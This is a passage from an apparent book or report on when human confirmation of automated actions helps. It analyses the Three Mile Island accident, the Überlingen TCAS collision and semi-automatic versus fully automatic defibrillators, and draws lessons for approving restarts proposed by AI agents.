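Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. The *pressuriser*, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on it could let out excess pressure. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979.

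| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | The pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down. |
| Within 15 seconds | Pressure rises and the relief valve opens. The protection system shuts down the reactor. The relief valve should now close, but it sticks open. |
| 2 min | Coolant is escaping and pressure has fallen. Emergency cooling starts automatically. |
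| About 4½ min | The operators stop one emergency pump and throttle the flow from the other. |
| 8 min | An operator finds that closed valves have kept backup feedwater from the steam generators, and opens them. |
| 73 to 100 min | The operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating because steam has mixed with the water. |
| 142 min | The crew closes a second valve behind the relief valve and stops the leak. |

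About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

They throttled it because the pressuriser's gauge showed a high and rising water level. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because without its steam cushion pressure would be hard to control. Normally a full pressuriser also meant a full reactor. But with the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, water and steam surged up into the tank while the reactor below was losing coolant. No gauge measured the water level in the reactor itself. A light on the panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

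People overruled a correct action by the machine. This false rejection did far more damage than the half-hour outage in the online shop example, so vetoes need as much scrutiny as approvals.

Blaming this on careless operators would be unfair. More than a hundred alarms went off at Three Mile Island in the first few minutes, and the crew had never been taught the lesson of a similar 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open, but their reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the leak after about 20 minutes.

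Asking a second operator to confirm the throttling would probably have changed nothing, because everyone in the room had the same training and was looking at the same gauge. A shift supervisor who had just arrived was the one who suspected the relief valve, more than two hours into the incident.

### Procedures for a crew that doesn't know what is wrong

Operators eventually have to stop the emergency pumps. If the pumps start on a false signal, for instance, leaving them on can overfill the system. It is hard to know when it is safe to stop them, and the older emergency procedures depended heavily on the crew's diagnosis.

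Beare and colleagues reproduce a procedure page typical of early 1981. Operators had to recognise the event before they could pick the right procedure. The page was more a series of reminders than detailed instructions, though it included an instruction to verify conditions by several indications and a warning not to take manual control unnecessarily while the automatic system was working properly.

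After Three Mile Island, the industry moved to *symptom-based procedures*. The crew responds to what the instruments show and works to keep the core covered and cooled, whatever the cause. Google's advice to mitigate first follows the same principle.

At a typical plant of Westinghouse design, the decision that went wrong at Three Mile Island is now a step with four conditions. The shift supervisor keeps an overview of the plant while another senior operator, the reader, reads the procedure aloud, though titles vary. The reader asks whether the water in the reactor is far enough below its boiling point, and an operator at the panel checks and replies with the number. The reader then asks whether the steam generators have enough water or feedwater, whether reactor pressure is steady or rising, and whether the pressuriser level is above a stated minimum.

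If all four answers are satisfactory, the reader orders the operator to stop a named pump. The operator repeats the order, the reader confirms the repetition is correct, and the operator then turns the switch and reports that the pump has stopped. If any answer is unsatisfactory, the crew follows the instructions in a second column on the page, which are to leave the pumps running and go to a specified place in the procedures.

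Four and a half minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level would have passed this test, but pressure was still falling and no feedwater was reaching the steam generators, so a crew following the step would have left the pumps on. The step works by making the crew look at evidence that could contradict the gauge they are already worried about. An approval screen for an agent's restart could similarly require two or three independent readings, such as the error rate at the payment provider, before the button becomes active.

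Repeating an order back catches a misheard word or the wrong pump, but not a bad decision, because the operator repeats a mistaken order just as accurately as a sound one. Power grid operators must also repeat certain spoken instructions, under rules described in the section on the law.

The NRC required plants to add a *shift technical adviser*, who has engineering training, stays away from the controls and might catch a bad decision. While the crew works through its procedure, the adviser typically uses a separate set of charts to check whether the core is still shut down, covered and cooled. This is close to an arrangement the aviation experiments did not test, in which the second person starts from different evidence. Plants changed their procedures, training and staffing within the same few years, so it is hard to say how much the adviser contributes.

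### How the chance of a diagnosis grows with time

To estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, engineers need to know the chance that the crew won't work out what is happening in time. Many have taken it from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published by the NRC as NUREG/CR-1278. Its standard *time-reliability curve* gives the chance that a crew still hasn't correctly diagnosed an event a given number of minutes after the first clear signal. The chance is 100% at one minute, 10% at ten minutes, 1% at twenty, 0.1% at thirty and 0.01% at sixty.

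The curve links the time allowed to the catch rate, which the inequality for judging a confirmation did not do. Suppose the engineer at the online shop diagnoses faults as fast as the handbook's crews, and always rejects a wrong restart after diagnosing the fault. The other numbers come from the earlier invented example, in which catching every wrong proposal would save an average of 30 minutes per proposal and false rejections would add 0.57 minutes.

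| Time allowed | Highest possible catch rate | Benefit (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Net benefit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0 | 1.57 | −1.57 |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 27 | 10.57 | 16.43 |
| 20 minutes | 99% | 29.7 | 20.57 | 9.13 |
| 30 minutes | 99.9% | 29.97 | 30.57 | −0.60 |

A confirmation required within a minute therefore does not count as a second diagnosis, but it still delays the repair. Waiting half an hour is also a mistake here, because the outage continues and there are few errors left to catch. Automation bias would lower every catch rate in the table.

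Nuclear designers largely avoid the trade-off between acting quickly and giving people time to think. Their safety systems keep the core cool while the crew decides what to do, so a half-hour delay does little harm. An online shop could similarly let an agent take a safe holding action immediately, such as sending customers to a spare server, and require confirmation only before the riskier restart.

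The curve's numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, note that the curve came primarily from expert opinion. A later NRC review criticised the use of a single curve for all conditions, with only a few factors to adjust it. The handbook itself gives wide margins of error, so its figure of 0.1% at thirty minutes could plausibly be 0.01% or 1%.

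Weston and colleagues also tested whether expert judgement could improve on a single curve. They had instructors and operators rate how hard various events were to recognise and evaluate, then timed crews on a simulator of the LaSalle plant in Illinois. The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the crews' times. The researchers dropped the ratings, grouped actions that were similar in practice, and drew ten separate curves from simulator times. Researchers are still collecting such data. In *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Jung (2024) uses simulator records to study the time crews need and the errors they make.

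The 100% failure rate at one minute also seems to conflict with Beare and colleagues' timings, in which nearly all crews acted within about a minute in six of the ten events. Those crews were probably mostly giving a practised response to a specific alarm that needed little diagnosis. A one-minute confirmation might work if the engineer only has to recognise one familiar and unambiguous signal. Judging whether an agent has correctly explained an unfamiliar failure is much closer to what the curve describes.

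### Losing the skill to step in

Even half an hour helps only if the operators know what to do with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that operators gradually lose this knowledge when their work is automated. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators seldom practise these parts, so their manual skill and their ability to recall how the plant behaves fade.

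Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone summoned by an alarm has no such preparation, and neither does an engineer who has just woken up.

Having an operator supervise the computer doesn't solve the problem. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to check them. When the computer also weighs more information, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which later generations might never acquire.

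Nuclear operators are a good test of this argument because they keep practising in simulators. Beare and colleagues studied crews on a five-day refresher course with about 16 hours of simulator time. The researchers note that every operator knows how to handle the large coolant leak that plants are built to withstand, although none had seen one in a working plant. Crews with more combined experience responded faster, but the link was weak. Training can therefore replace much of the missing experience for foreseen emergencies.

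Simulator training helps less with faults that nobody has thought to simulate, and Bainbridge's argument is strongest for these faults. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Google takes the opposite view on preserving manual skill, as discussed in the section on its agents.

In newer control rooms, a computer also handles part of the procedure. It can display each step beside the relevant readings and track the crew's place. In an experiment that Converse reported to the NRC in 1995, eight pairs of licensed operators handled simulated accidents using both paper and computerised procedures. They made half as many errors with the computer but were slower to start the procedure. With only eight pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The delay would matter little in a plant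 that can go half an hour without operator action.

Some newer reactors can go much longer without operator action. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after the accidents in its safety analysis, and several designers of small reactors want one crew to run more than one reactor. These designs remove most of the time pressure, but they also leave each operator with less to practise.

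Digital systems can also fail in ways that are hard to see. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) now provides the NRC with guidance on this problem. If a computerised procedure marks a step complete using a faulty sensor, and the operator accepts the result, the crew is again relying on a single gauge.

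## Collision warnings and the Überlingen accident

Pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute to think, compared with the half hour that operators of a nuclear plant may have. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) chooses an escape manoeuvre for them, but on most aircraft a pilot must fly it. In effect, the pilot has only seconds to consent to the system's choice.

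### How TCAS works

An airliner carries a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries from radar stations and other aircraft. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes, finds the direction with a special antenna and reads the altitude from the reply. Every second it recalculates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point.

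*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, a voice calling "traffic, traffic", which warns the pilots to look out and get ready. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close, it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

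The system is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. That pilot will have moved about 700 feet vertically by the time the aircraft meet. If both started at the same height and both pilots comply, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one pilot does nothing, the gap is about 700 feet. If one pilot moves in the same direction as the other, there may be no gap.

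TCAS takes no account of the controller's instructions to either aircraft, as *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains. A controller's mistake therefore can't cause an error in TCAS's instructions, but the pilot may receive contradictory instructions from TCAS and the controller at the same time.

### The last two minutes at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev Tu-154M flying west were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual conflict warning and main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second desk, on another frequency.

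An instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat was in command, while a captain under supervision flew from the left. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

| Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the Karlsruhe control centre. Controllers there try eleven times to phone Zurich, without success. |
| 50 | TCAS issues "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft. |
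| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The instructor orders the descent before the message ends. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS issues "climb, climb". The Boeing's TCAS issues "descend, descend", and its captain begins to comply within two seconds. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor answers, "He is guiding us down." |
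| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the instructor acknowledges it. The controller then wrongly tells the crew that the other aircraft is to their right. |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent", and the captain complies. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller has turned to the Airbus and does not take in the message. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb". The copilot again points out the instruction. |
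| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. All 71 people on board died. The controller's order came at least a minute too late to keep the required separation, but the Tupolev would still have crossed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The TCAS instructions would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them, according to a simulation that Switzerland cited in a statement published with the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

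TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, so they never met this condition.

An engineer supervising several agents could create a similar problem. Suppose one agent proposes moving traffic to a second cluster and another proposes adding servers there. Approving the first and rejecting the second could overload the cluster, even though approving both or neither would be safe. A confirmation screen should therefore show which actions depend on each other.

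### Two ways to read the rules

The Boeing's captain had practised responding to RAs in a simulator a week earlier. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS and said the pilots had never faced a real alert.

The rules gave the pilots little help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had published a warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a resolution advisory (RA), but had put it in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures expressly left captains free to use "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, but did not cover what to do when an RA and a controller's order arrived together.

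The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with their clearance. But it also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the system mattered only when no controller was available.

The Tupolev's manual was also inconsistent. It prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, but it described correct execution of controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and called its RA responses recommendations. The crew could find support in it for either the instructor's choice to obey the controller or the copilot's case for climbing, and had no clear statement of which instruction took priority.

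European guidance from 1998 told pilots to follow the resolution advisory (RA) if it conflicted with the controller's instruction, but the guidance had no legal force for either airline. FlightGlobal reported that the collision showed how much governments' advice to pilots differed.

Russia disputed part of the German account, arguing that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the RA because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them about traffic above them at 36,000. This may explain why they kept descending after the controller's message. But the RA had first sounded about 16 seconds before that message, when the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet.

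### Why the machine's instruction comes first

The danger was already known from a near-collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people, in which about 100 people were hurt. Japan's investigators asked ICAO to stress the importance of following an RA over a conflicting order from a controller. The Überlingen collision happened before a review of this recommendation was due to begin. In a letter to governments, Costa Pereira (2002), then ICAO's secretary general, said the review would start that October.

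The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow an RA immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre against it. They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and the controller must then not try to change their flight path. When the danger has passed, the pilots return to their clearance.

There are good reasons for giving TCAS priority. It coordinates the two aircraft, whereas the Zurich controller gave an order to one crew without knowing what the other was about to do. It also uses fresher data, recalculating every second, while the BFU had to recommend that Swiss radar displays update at least every eight seconds. The controller's first order took nearly eight seconds to say. An RA appears only when normal separation has failed or is about to fail, so a conflicting order from the controller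 responsible for that separation is a poor reason to distrust the RA.

A pilot is unlikely to improve on the RA by thinking it over. Once the aircraft should be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, each second of hesitation loses 25 feet of separation. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height on a dark night. In the earlier inequality, the harm from delay is therefore very large and the catch rate is probably low.

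The rule gives pilots standing permission to disobey a controller in one defined case, and a traffic advisory alone does not qualify. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* describes a crew that stopped a descent after only a traffic advisory, and reminds pilots that they must still obey the controller at that stage.

A settled rule also helps a junior colleague to object. The Tupolev's copilot spoke up twice, but had to challenge the commander's judgement and the controller's authority. If everyone in the cockpit had known that an RA came first, the copilot could have cited the rule. An organisation that lets both an agent and an incident commander give instructions to an on-call engineer should likewise decide beforehand whose instruction takes priority, and in which circumstances, so that the engineer doesn't have to work it out while the two disagree.

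### Unnecessary and unflyable instructions

A strict rule makes pilots obey some unnecessary instructions. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an estimate that more than half of European RAs came from two routine situations. In one, an aircraft is climbing quickly and its pilots plan to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft, but TCAS has no data on their plan and projects that the climb will continue.

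Obeying such an RA usually disrupts the flight very little, because the pilots only have to slow or stop the climb early. The rule also limits any change in their path to what is necessary. Better engineering can prevent some of these alerts. Airbus offers a function that slows the aircraft sooner as it nears its assigned level. Airbus' *Safe handling of TCAS alerts* (2021) presents it as a way to reduce RAs in congested airspace.

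Pilots may refuse a TCAS resolution advisory if following it would jeopardise the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take precedence. This leaves pilots a veto where they may have information that TCAS lacks, such as the state of their own aircraft. TCAS also suppresses some instructions near the ground. On the Tupolev, for example, it would not call for an increased descent below 1,450 feet.

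Older German and American guidance also let pilots disregard an RA if they could see the other aircraft and were sure they would miss it. The current European rule has no such exception. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may misjudge its height, as anyone easily would have at Überlingen.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no RA against one that doesn't report its altitude. The priority rule doesn't help in these cases, so pilots still depend on controllers and on seeing the other aircraft themselves.

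A correct instruction can fail if its wording is unclear. Learmount reports that an Airbus A319 crew responded to "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster, which nearly caused a collision. The phrase did not specify a direction. The newer version of TCAS uses "level off" instead.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots who know the rule may still fly the manoeuvre incorrectly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted at least eight seconds and could judge the pilots' response to about 1,030 of them.

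| First instruction | Followed at 8 s | Opposite at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Opposite at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Level off (do not descend) | 42% | 41% | 68% | 15% |
| Level off (do not climb) | 44% | 43% | 58% | 22% |
| All types | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |

The other responses were either too weak or stronger than necessary. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, called the trend alarming.

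The eight-second results understate how well pilots responded. The standard allows five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate, so a pilot who did everything correctly could narrowly miss the target. Many of the "opposite" responses to a level-off instruction may also have come from aircraft that were still slowing a fast climb or descent, which would explain why so many disappeared by 12 seconds.

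Most of the pilots given climb or descend instructions were still manoeuvring too weakly after 12 seconds, so slow reactions do not explain these results. The figures may overstate the problem, because the comparison included only RAs that lasted 12 seconds, and a weak response can make an RA last longer.

An earlier survey, *TCAS RA Survey*, used pilots' own accounts and estimated a lower rate, with pilots failing to follow about 11% of RAs. The strict radar test probably explains part of the gap, but pilots who reacted weakly may also remember having complied. The survey also found gaps in training. Pilots practised the more demanding types of RA, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

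EUROCONTROL cautioned that the radar study was "not well placed" to show directly whether poor compliance made flying less safe, FlightGlobal reported. But the aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed their RAs correctly, which is what TCAS is meant to achieve.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Airbus responded to poor compliance by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when an RA sounds, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre without needing the pilot's consent, though the pilot can still stop it by disconnecting the autopilot. If the pilot is flying by hand, bars on the display show how to move the controls to reach the right vertical speed, as Botargues explains in *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode*.

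All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. Older aircraft stay in service for decades, though, and in September 2021 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family had it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. A European research project with Airbus proposed extending automatic responses to every aircraft with TCAS. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* argues that the system provides less safety benefit when pilots don't respond as expected.

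In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68% of runs. Training helped, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because climbing towards another aircraft looks wrong, even when it is the safest way past.

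## Defibrillators that wait for a person to press the button

Airbus let the autopilot fly the escape manoeuvre without the pilot's consent. Defibrillator makers face a similar choice, because a machine that can tell when a heart needs a shock can also deliver it. Most public defibrillators still wait for a rescuer to press a button. Researchers have directly compared these with defibrillators that deliver the shock automatically, providing some evidence of what confirmation adds.

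### What the machine decides and what the rescuer checks

In many cardiac arrests the heart goes into *ventricular fibrillation*, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return. Until then, rescuers press on the chest to keep some blood moving. Each minute of delay before the shock lowers the probability of survival by 3–6%, according to *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025).

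An *automated external defibrillator* (AED) lets an untrained person give this shock. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest and keeps everyone clear while the device analyses the heart rhythm. If a shock could help, the device charges. A *semi-automatic* AED then tells the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock, while a *fully automatic* one warns people to stay clear and delivers it without a button press.

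A semi-automatic defibrillator delivers a shock only with the rescuer's consent, whereas a fully automatic one gives the rescuer a few seconds to veto the shock by switching the device off or pulling off a pad.

Neither design requires the rescuer to repeat the diagnosis. Few bystanders could interpret a heart trace, and the machine does it well. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 recordings from real emergencies. The devices detected 99% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and correctly identified 98% of the rhythms that did not need a shock.

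The rescuer has to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, because the shock could pass through that person too. The AED can't see whether anyone is, since it has only the electrodes on the patient's chest.

The European guidelines say to attach an AED only to someone who is unresponsive and breathing abnormally. A rescuer who attaches the pads of a fully automatic device has therefore already judged that the patient may need a shock, and attaching them is a form of standing permission for the device to do the rest.

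### The Aachen experiment

In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (2005), Beckers, Fries and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students at the University of Aachen. They randomly gave half the students a semi-automatic device and the other half an automatic one. Both were training versions of the same model and delivered no current.

Each student entered alone and was told that the patient was unconscious, not breathing and without signs of circulation. The student then had four minutes to deliver a shock to a manikin in a zipped jacket, while three physicians watched and recorded the results. The following week, the students attended a 15-minute lecture on cardiac arrest, pad placement, safety and general defibrillator use. They then repeated the test with the same type of device.

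| Test | Device | Mean time to shock | Delivered a shock safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lecture | Semi-automatic | 77.5 s | 92.4% |
| Before the lecture | Automatic | 85.2 s | 95.8% |
| After the lecture | Semi-automatic | 55.0 s | 95.8% |
| After the lecture | Automatic | 59.6 s | 97.5% |

Students with the button were faster both times, by statistically significant margins, even though pressing it is an extra step. This was partly because the automatic device waited three seconds after the other would have been ready to fire. Beckers and colleagues thought this delay too short to explain the whole gap and suspected that the software and its voice prompts also contributed. The rest of the gap probably arose before the device had charged, when both groups had the same tasks, so it is weak evidence that a button saves time.

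Requiring the button did not measurably improve safety. The automatic group did slightly better in both rounds, but a difference as large as the one in the first round would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

The safety percentages also combine two kinds of failure, delivering no shock and delivering one while touching the manikin. Ten students in the first round delivered no shock, which leaves only about four who delivered an unsafe one. In the second round, five students with the semi-automatic device delivered an unsafe shock. Every shock from the automatic device was safe, but three students in that group never delivered one. Confused by the voice prompts, they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button it did not need.

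These three had used the device a week earlier and had since heard the lecture. People who expect a machine to wait for their approval may interfere when it doesn't, so an automatic device has to make clear that no one needs to do anything. An engineer who is used to approving every restart could make a similar mistake when an agent starts acting under standing permission.

The lecture and the first attempt together made more difference than the type of device. They cut the average time from 81 to 57 seconds and raised correct pad placement from 86% to 93%. Beckers and colleagues concluded that after the lecture every student could deliver a shock within a minute, but their results include times of up to 95 seconds.

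A manikin study can't show whether either device saves more lives or how often people receive accidental shocks. This one also left out much of what makes the safety check difficult. The students only had to keep their own hands off the manikin, with no bystander to move away, no distressed relative holding the patient's hand and no second rescuer pressing on the chest.

### Adding a bystander

Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2007) ran a harder test in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*. They randomly assigned 176 laypeople to use either a fully automatic defibrillator or one that waits for the rescuer to press the button, in a simulated cardiac arrest with a bystander present. They wanted to see whether the fully automatic device might shock someone other than the patient because the rescuer does not control its timing.

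The rescuer and the bystander were both safe in 34% of cases with the automatic device (23 of 68) and 18% with the semi-automatic one (15 of 82). A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The bystander alone was safe in 37% of cases with the automatic device and 23% with the semi-automatic one, but this difference is less certain.

Both results are poor. With the semi-automatic device, at least one person was unsafe in more than four cases out of five, even though the rescuer could have waited for everyone to move before pressing the button. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic device did better because it gave extra instructions and rescuers using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander. If so, an automatic warning that everybody can hear may protect a bystander better than a button that keeps the rescuer busy.

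Current guidelines accept both designs. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) tell rescuers to make sure nobody is touching the patient, then explain that some devices shock automatically while others need a button press. The European guidelines give the same instructions. They also cite simulation studies, one by Hosmans and colleagues and an earlier one with nursing students, which suggest that fully automatic devices are safer, reduce errors and shorten the time to a shock. The evidence on speed conflicts, since the Aachen students were slower with the automatic device.

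### When nobody presses the button

A rescuer who fails to press the button withholds a treatment that the patient probably needs. In the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues studied, the devices advised 1,091 shocks, and patients did not receive 59 of them (5%). The rescuer failed to deliver the shock in 33 of these cases, someone had removed the device in 17, and the rescuer pressed the off button in 8. The remaining case had another cause.

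Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic devices might prevent most such errors. These devices could plausibly have prevented the 33 missed shocks, or 56% of the total. But some of the rescuers may have had a good reason to wait, and an automatic device would not help if someone had removed it or switched it off.

About 4% of the shock recommendations (44) were wrong, more often because of how the rescuer had used the device than because of the device itself. The rescuer could in theory have withheld these shocks by not pressing the button, but one who can't read the rhythm is unlikely to catch the error. The errors seem to have done little harm, since only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's heart rhythm.

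Accidental shocks to other people appear to be rare as well. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) found 29 adverse events reported in the medical literature. Many minor shocks probably go unreported, so this number does not give a rate. But both sets of current guidelines call the risk to rescuers low.

The harm that the button prevents is rare, and rescuers often fail to make the check it is meant to prompt. Under the inequality for judging a confirmation, both facts weaken the case for requiring the button.

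### What a few seconds cost

Rescuers must stop pressing on the chest before a shock, and almost no blood flows during this *pre-shock pause*. In *Perishock pause* (2011), Cheskes and colleagues measured the pause in 815 patients who had a shockable rhythm outside hospital. The odds of survival were about half as high when the pause lasted at least 20 seconds as when it lasted less than 10, though the plausible range was wide, from about a quarter to four-fifths.

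Their model linked every extra five seconds of pause before the shock, up to a pause of 40 seconds, to an 18% fall in survival. If 30 in 100 patients survived with a short pause, for example, the model would predict about 25 survivors with five more seconds and 20 with ten. The length of the pause after the shock was not significantly linked to survival.

These figures may overstate the effect of the pause itself, because crews that pause for longer may also be less skilled in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. But later data from a larger group of patients also linked longer pauses to worse outcomes, and there is a clear physical reason to expect harm, since blood stops flowing during the pause.

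A brief safety check still seems reasonable. *Development of the probability of return of spontaneous circulation* used ECG recordings to estimate how a patient's chance of recovery changes while compressions are paused. The chance fell steadily, with no sharp drop in the first five seconds. According to the study, a pause of a couple of seconds to protect rescuers may be acceptable.

Much of the delay with public defibrillators comes from their spoken instructions. Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022) had first-year medical students in Innsbruck use four devices on a manikin (*Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*). The average time from the start of the shock announcement to the shock ranged from 5.3 to 14.3 seconds, depending on the device. The slowest device took about ten seconds to announce the shock and charge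 before it prompted the user to press the button.

Müller, Poenicke and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of basic life support*, found even larger differences among eight devices. When an instructor waited for each instruction to finish before acting, compressions stopped for 12 to 46 seconds around the shock. When the instructor acted as early as possible, they stopped for 1 to 19 seconds.

Where the rescuer puts the device can also affect how soon the first shock comes. *Superior-head automated external defibrillator placement during single-rescuer cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 32 healthcare workers each operated an AED alone on a manikin. The first shock came 15 to 26 seconds sooner with the AED above the patient's head than in three other positions. That is several times the difference between the two kinds of device in Aachen. An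 organisation that finds its approvals too slow should check how long people take to reach and read the request before it removes the approval.

### How a hospital team clears the bed

Hospital teams usually have more people and a manual defibrillator, which requires a trained person to read the rhythm. The team leader assigns one member to operate it. That person calls "stand clear", checks the bed and presses the button, so it is clear who is responsible for the check.

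The operator normally clears the bed in two stages. While the defibrillator charges, one person continues chest compressions. The operator tells everyone else to stand clear and has any free-flowing oxygen moved away. When the defibrillator is ready, the operator tells the person doing compressions to stand clear, looks along the patient and the bed, and delivers the shock, after which compressions restart immediately.

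By the final check, only one person should still be touching the patient. Most of the safety work happens while the machine is charging and chest compressions are keeping blood moving, so it adds almost no time to the pause in compressions.

Some public devices lose this advantage because they don't allow compressions during charging. Müller and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have wanted to avoid confusing untrained people by telling them to resume compressions for a few seconds and then stop again. They call for tests of whether laypeople could follow such an instruction.

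An agent could use the hospital team's approach for a restart. While it prepares a backup or starts a spare server, it could ask the engineer to check whether anyone is working on the affected database. For the final confirmation, the engineer would then only need to verify that nothing had changed.

### Checking the scene instead of the diagnosis

Asking a person whether the patient needs a shock is a request for a second diagnosis, whereas asking whether anyone is touching the patient is a request for a fact that the machine doesn't have and couldn't get from even a perfect reading of the heart rhythm.

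Checking the scene can also be much faster than making a diagnosis. On the nuclear handbook's curve, a crew gets no credit for a diagnosis within one minute, but a rescuer can look along a patient's body in a second or two. Checking the scene can therefore be worthwhile in emergencies that leave no time for a second diagnosis.

The two checks also call for different responses when something is wrong. An engineer who finds that an agent has misdiagnosed a fault should usually reject the restart, but a rescuer who sees someone holding the patient's hand should still deliver the shock after moving that person away. The rescuer's confirmation controls when the shock happens, and never delivering it is an error. Xu and colleagues counted both failing to clear the patient and failing to deliver an advised shock as critical errors.

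An approval screen that offers only Approve and Reject works badly here. In the case of the colleague moving a database by hand, a better screen would ask "Is anyone changing this database now?" and let the engineer delay the restart until the colleague finishes. The engineer could answer without reading the agent's logs, but might have to ask the team.

Sometimes the organisation can make the hidden fact visible to the machine. If engineers set a lock before changing a database by hand, the agent can check the lock and wait, so nobody has to confirm that the database is free. This works only if engineers set the lock reliably, even in an emergency. A public defibrillator can't depend on such a rule, because a frightened bystander may touch the patient without telling anyone.

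## Automatic containment of cyberattacks

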